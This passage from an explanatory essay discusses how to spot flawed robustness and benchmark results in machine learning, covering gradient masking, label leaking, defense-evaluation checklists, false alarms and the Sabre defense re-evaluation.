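Higher accuracy under attack than without one has exposed both a leak and masked gradients. Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking this way in 2016, and the same pattern was one of the signs that Sabre's gradients were misleading the attack. This check requires an attack, so it can't reveal a leak in an ordinary accuracy test.

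A score that seems too good for the difficulty of the task can also point to either kind of artifact. That suspicion led Verma to examine ISOT, and it would have been reasonable for Sabre too. But this clue works only if the false score is very high. Some of the false scores described earlier were believable, such as the 32.8% for random resizing and the correlation of 0.48 in the brain-scan study.

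Clues found by inspecting a dataset or a defense don't carry over from one field to the other. A reader can't learn anything about an attack's gradient by comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers, or about duplicates in the test set by finding a rounding step in a defense. A skeptical reader who knows only one of the two fields will tend to look only for that field's clues.

### When a checklist becomes a form

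Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues did not satisfy them all, although it was one of the strongest defenses known. Each item is on the list because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken defenses. The list therefore covers past mistakes, and Carlini and colleagues expected the common mistakes to change.

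Some papers on defenses now include these checks as a routine section. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) report three in *Stylized Adversarial Defense*. Attacks transferred from other models did less damage than direct ones, a 20-step attack left 80.7% accuracy compared with 85.0% for a one-step attack, and accuracy fell as the attack budget grew, much as it did for Feature Scattering. They conclude that their defense does not rely on masking.

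These checks were sensible, and Naseer and colleagues also ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps and published their code and models. Nothing in the list suggests that their defense is weak, but the checks can't establish that it is robust. Feature Scattering also passed the checks on iterative attacks and large budgets, even though tests with projected gradient descent had greatly overestimated its robustness.

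An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the 2019 checklist, mostly with one line per item. Under the threat model item, it states that the defense does not use masked gradients, although the other checks are meant to test this. The appendix also lists a random search and an attack designed for this model, so short answers don't necessarily mean careless work. But readers can't tell from such a list how hard the designers tried to break their defense.

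### Good results that are real

A suspicious result can also be partly or wholly genuine. When Arp and colleagues removed the unused templates from the programmers' test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed the templates from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The models could therefore recognize programming style, although the first test alone could suggest that they recognized little besides the templates. They had relied on the templates because those were easier to use.

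How often suspicion is justified depends on how common flaws are. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader doubts 80% of flawed results and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 results are flawed, the reader doubts 40 flawed and 10 sound ones, and is right 80% of the time. If only 10 are flawed, the reader doubts 8 flawed and 18 sound ones, and is right 31% of the time. The same habit can therefore be useful for new defenses but produce mostly false alarms in a field with few errors.

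A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to another test, such as running an attack for twice as many steps. It does more harm if a reviewer rejects a sound paper or a benchmark designer deletes good questions. In TruthfulQA, the number of negative words was the most useful of the six features. But the questions are about common misconceptions, so "no" is often the natural answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Their cleaning removed 40% of the pairs, some of which may have been good. With 476 pairs instead of 790, the uncertainty due to chance is also about 29% larger.

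Impossible results rarely cause false alarms, because they reveal a faulty attack even if the defense is good.

### What a skeptic needs to see

Leakage and masking also differ in what an outsider needs in order to check a suspicion:

| What is available | Weak search for adversarial examples | Leakage and shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Impossible figures | Implausibly good figures, and a faulty split if the paper describes it |
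| The test data | Almost nothing | Duplicates within it, and clues in labels or wording |
| The code | Steps that break the gradient, and mistakes in the attack | Mistakes in splitting and preparing the data |
| The trained model | A stronger attack on the same model | Tests of whether the model uses a suspected clue |
| The training data | Almost nothing | Contamination and overlap with the test set |

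Verma and Namjoo and colleagues could start with public datasets and simple models of their own. Re-testing a defense usually takes more help from its designers. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the ICLR defenses, they spent five times longer re-implementing than testing them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to publish their code, the exact trained model from the paper and a simple script that runs the whole defense on an input. They counted only about one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten proposing new ones.

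Published code helps only if it matches the experiments. Sabre's designers at first had no trained CIFAR-10 model to share, so Carlini trained one himself. After his second attack, they said the defense needed different adjustments for that dataset. They also told him that they had accidentally left the rounding step, a necessary part of Sabre, out of the first release, but later said the paper had used a version without it. When he ran that version with the standard attack, accuracy was 100%, whereas the paper had reported 93%.
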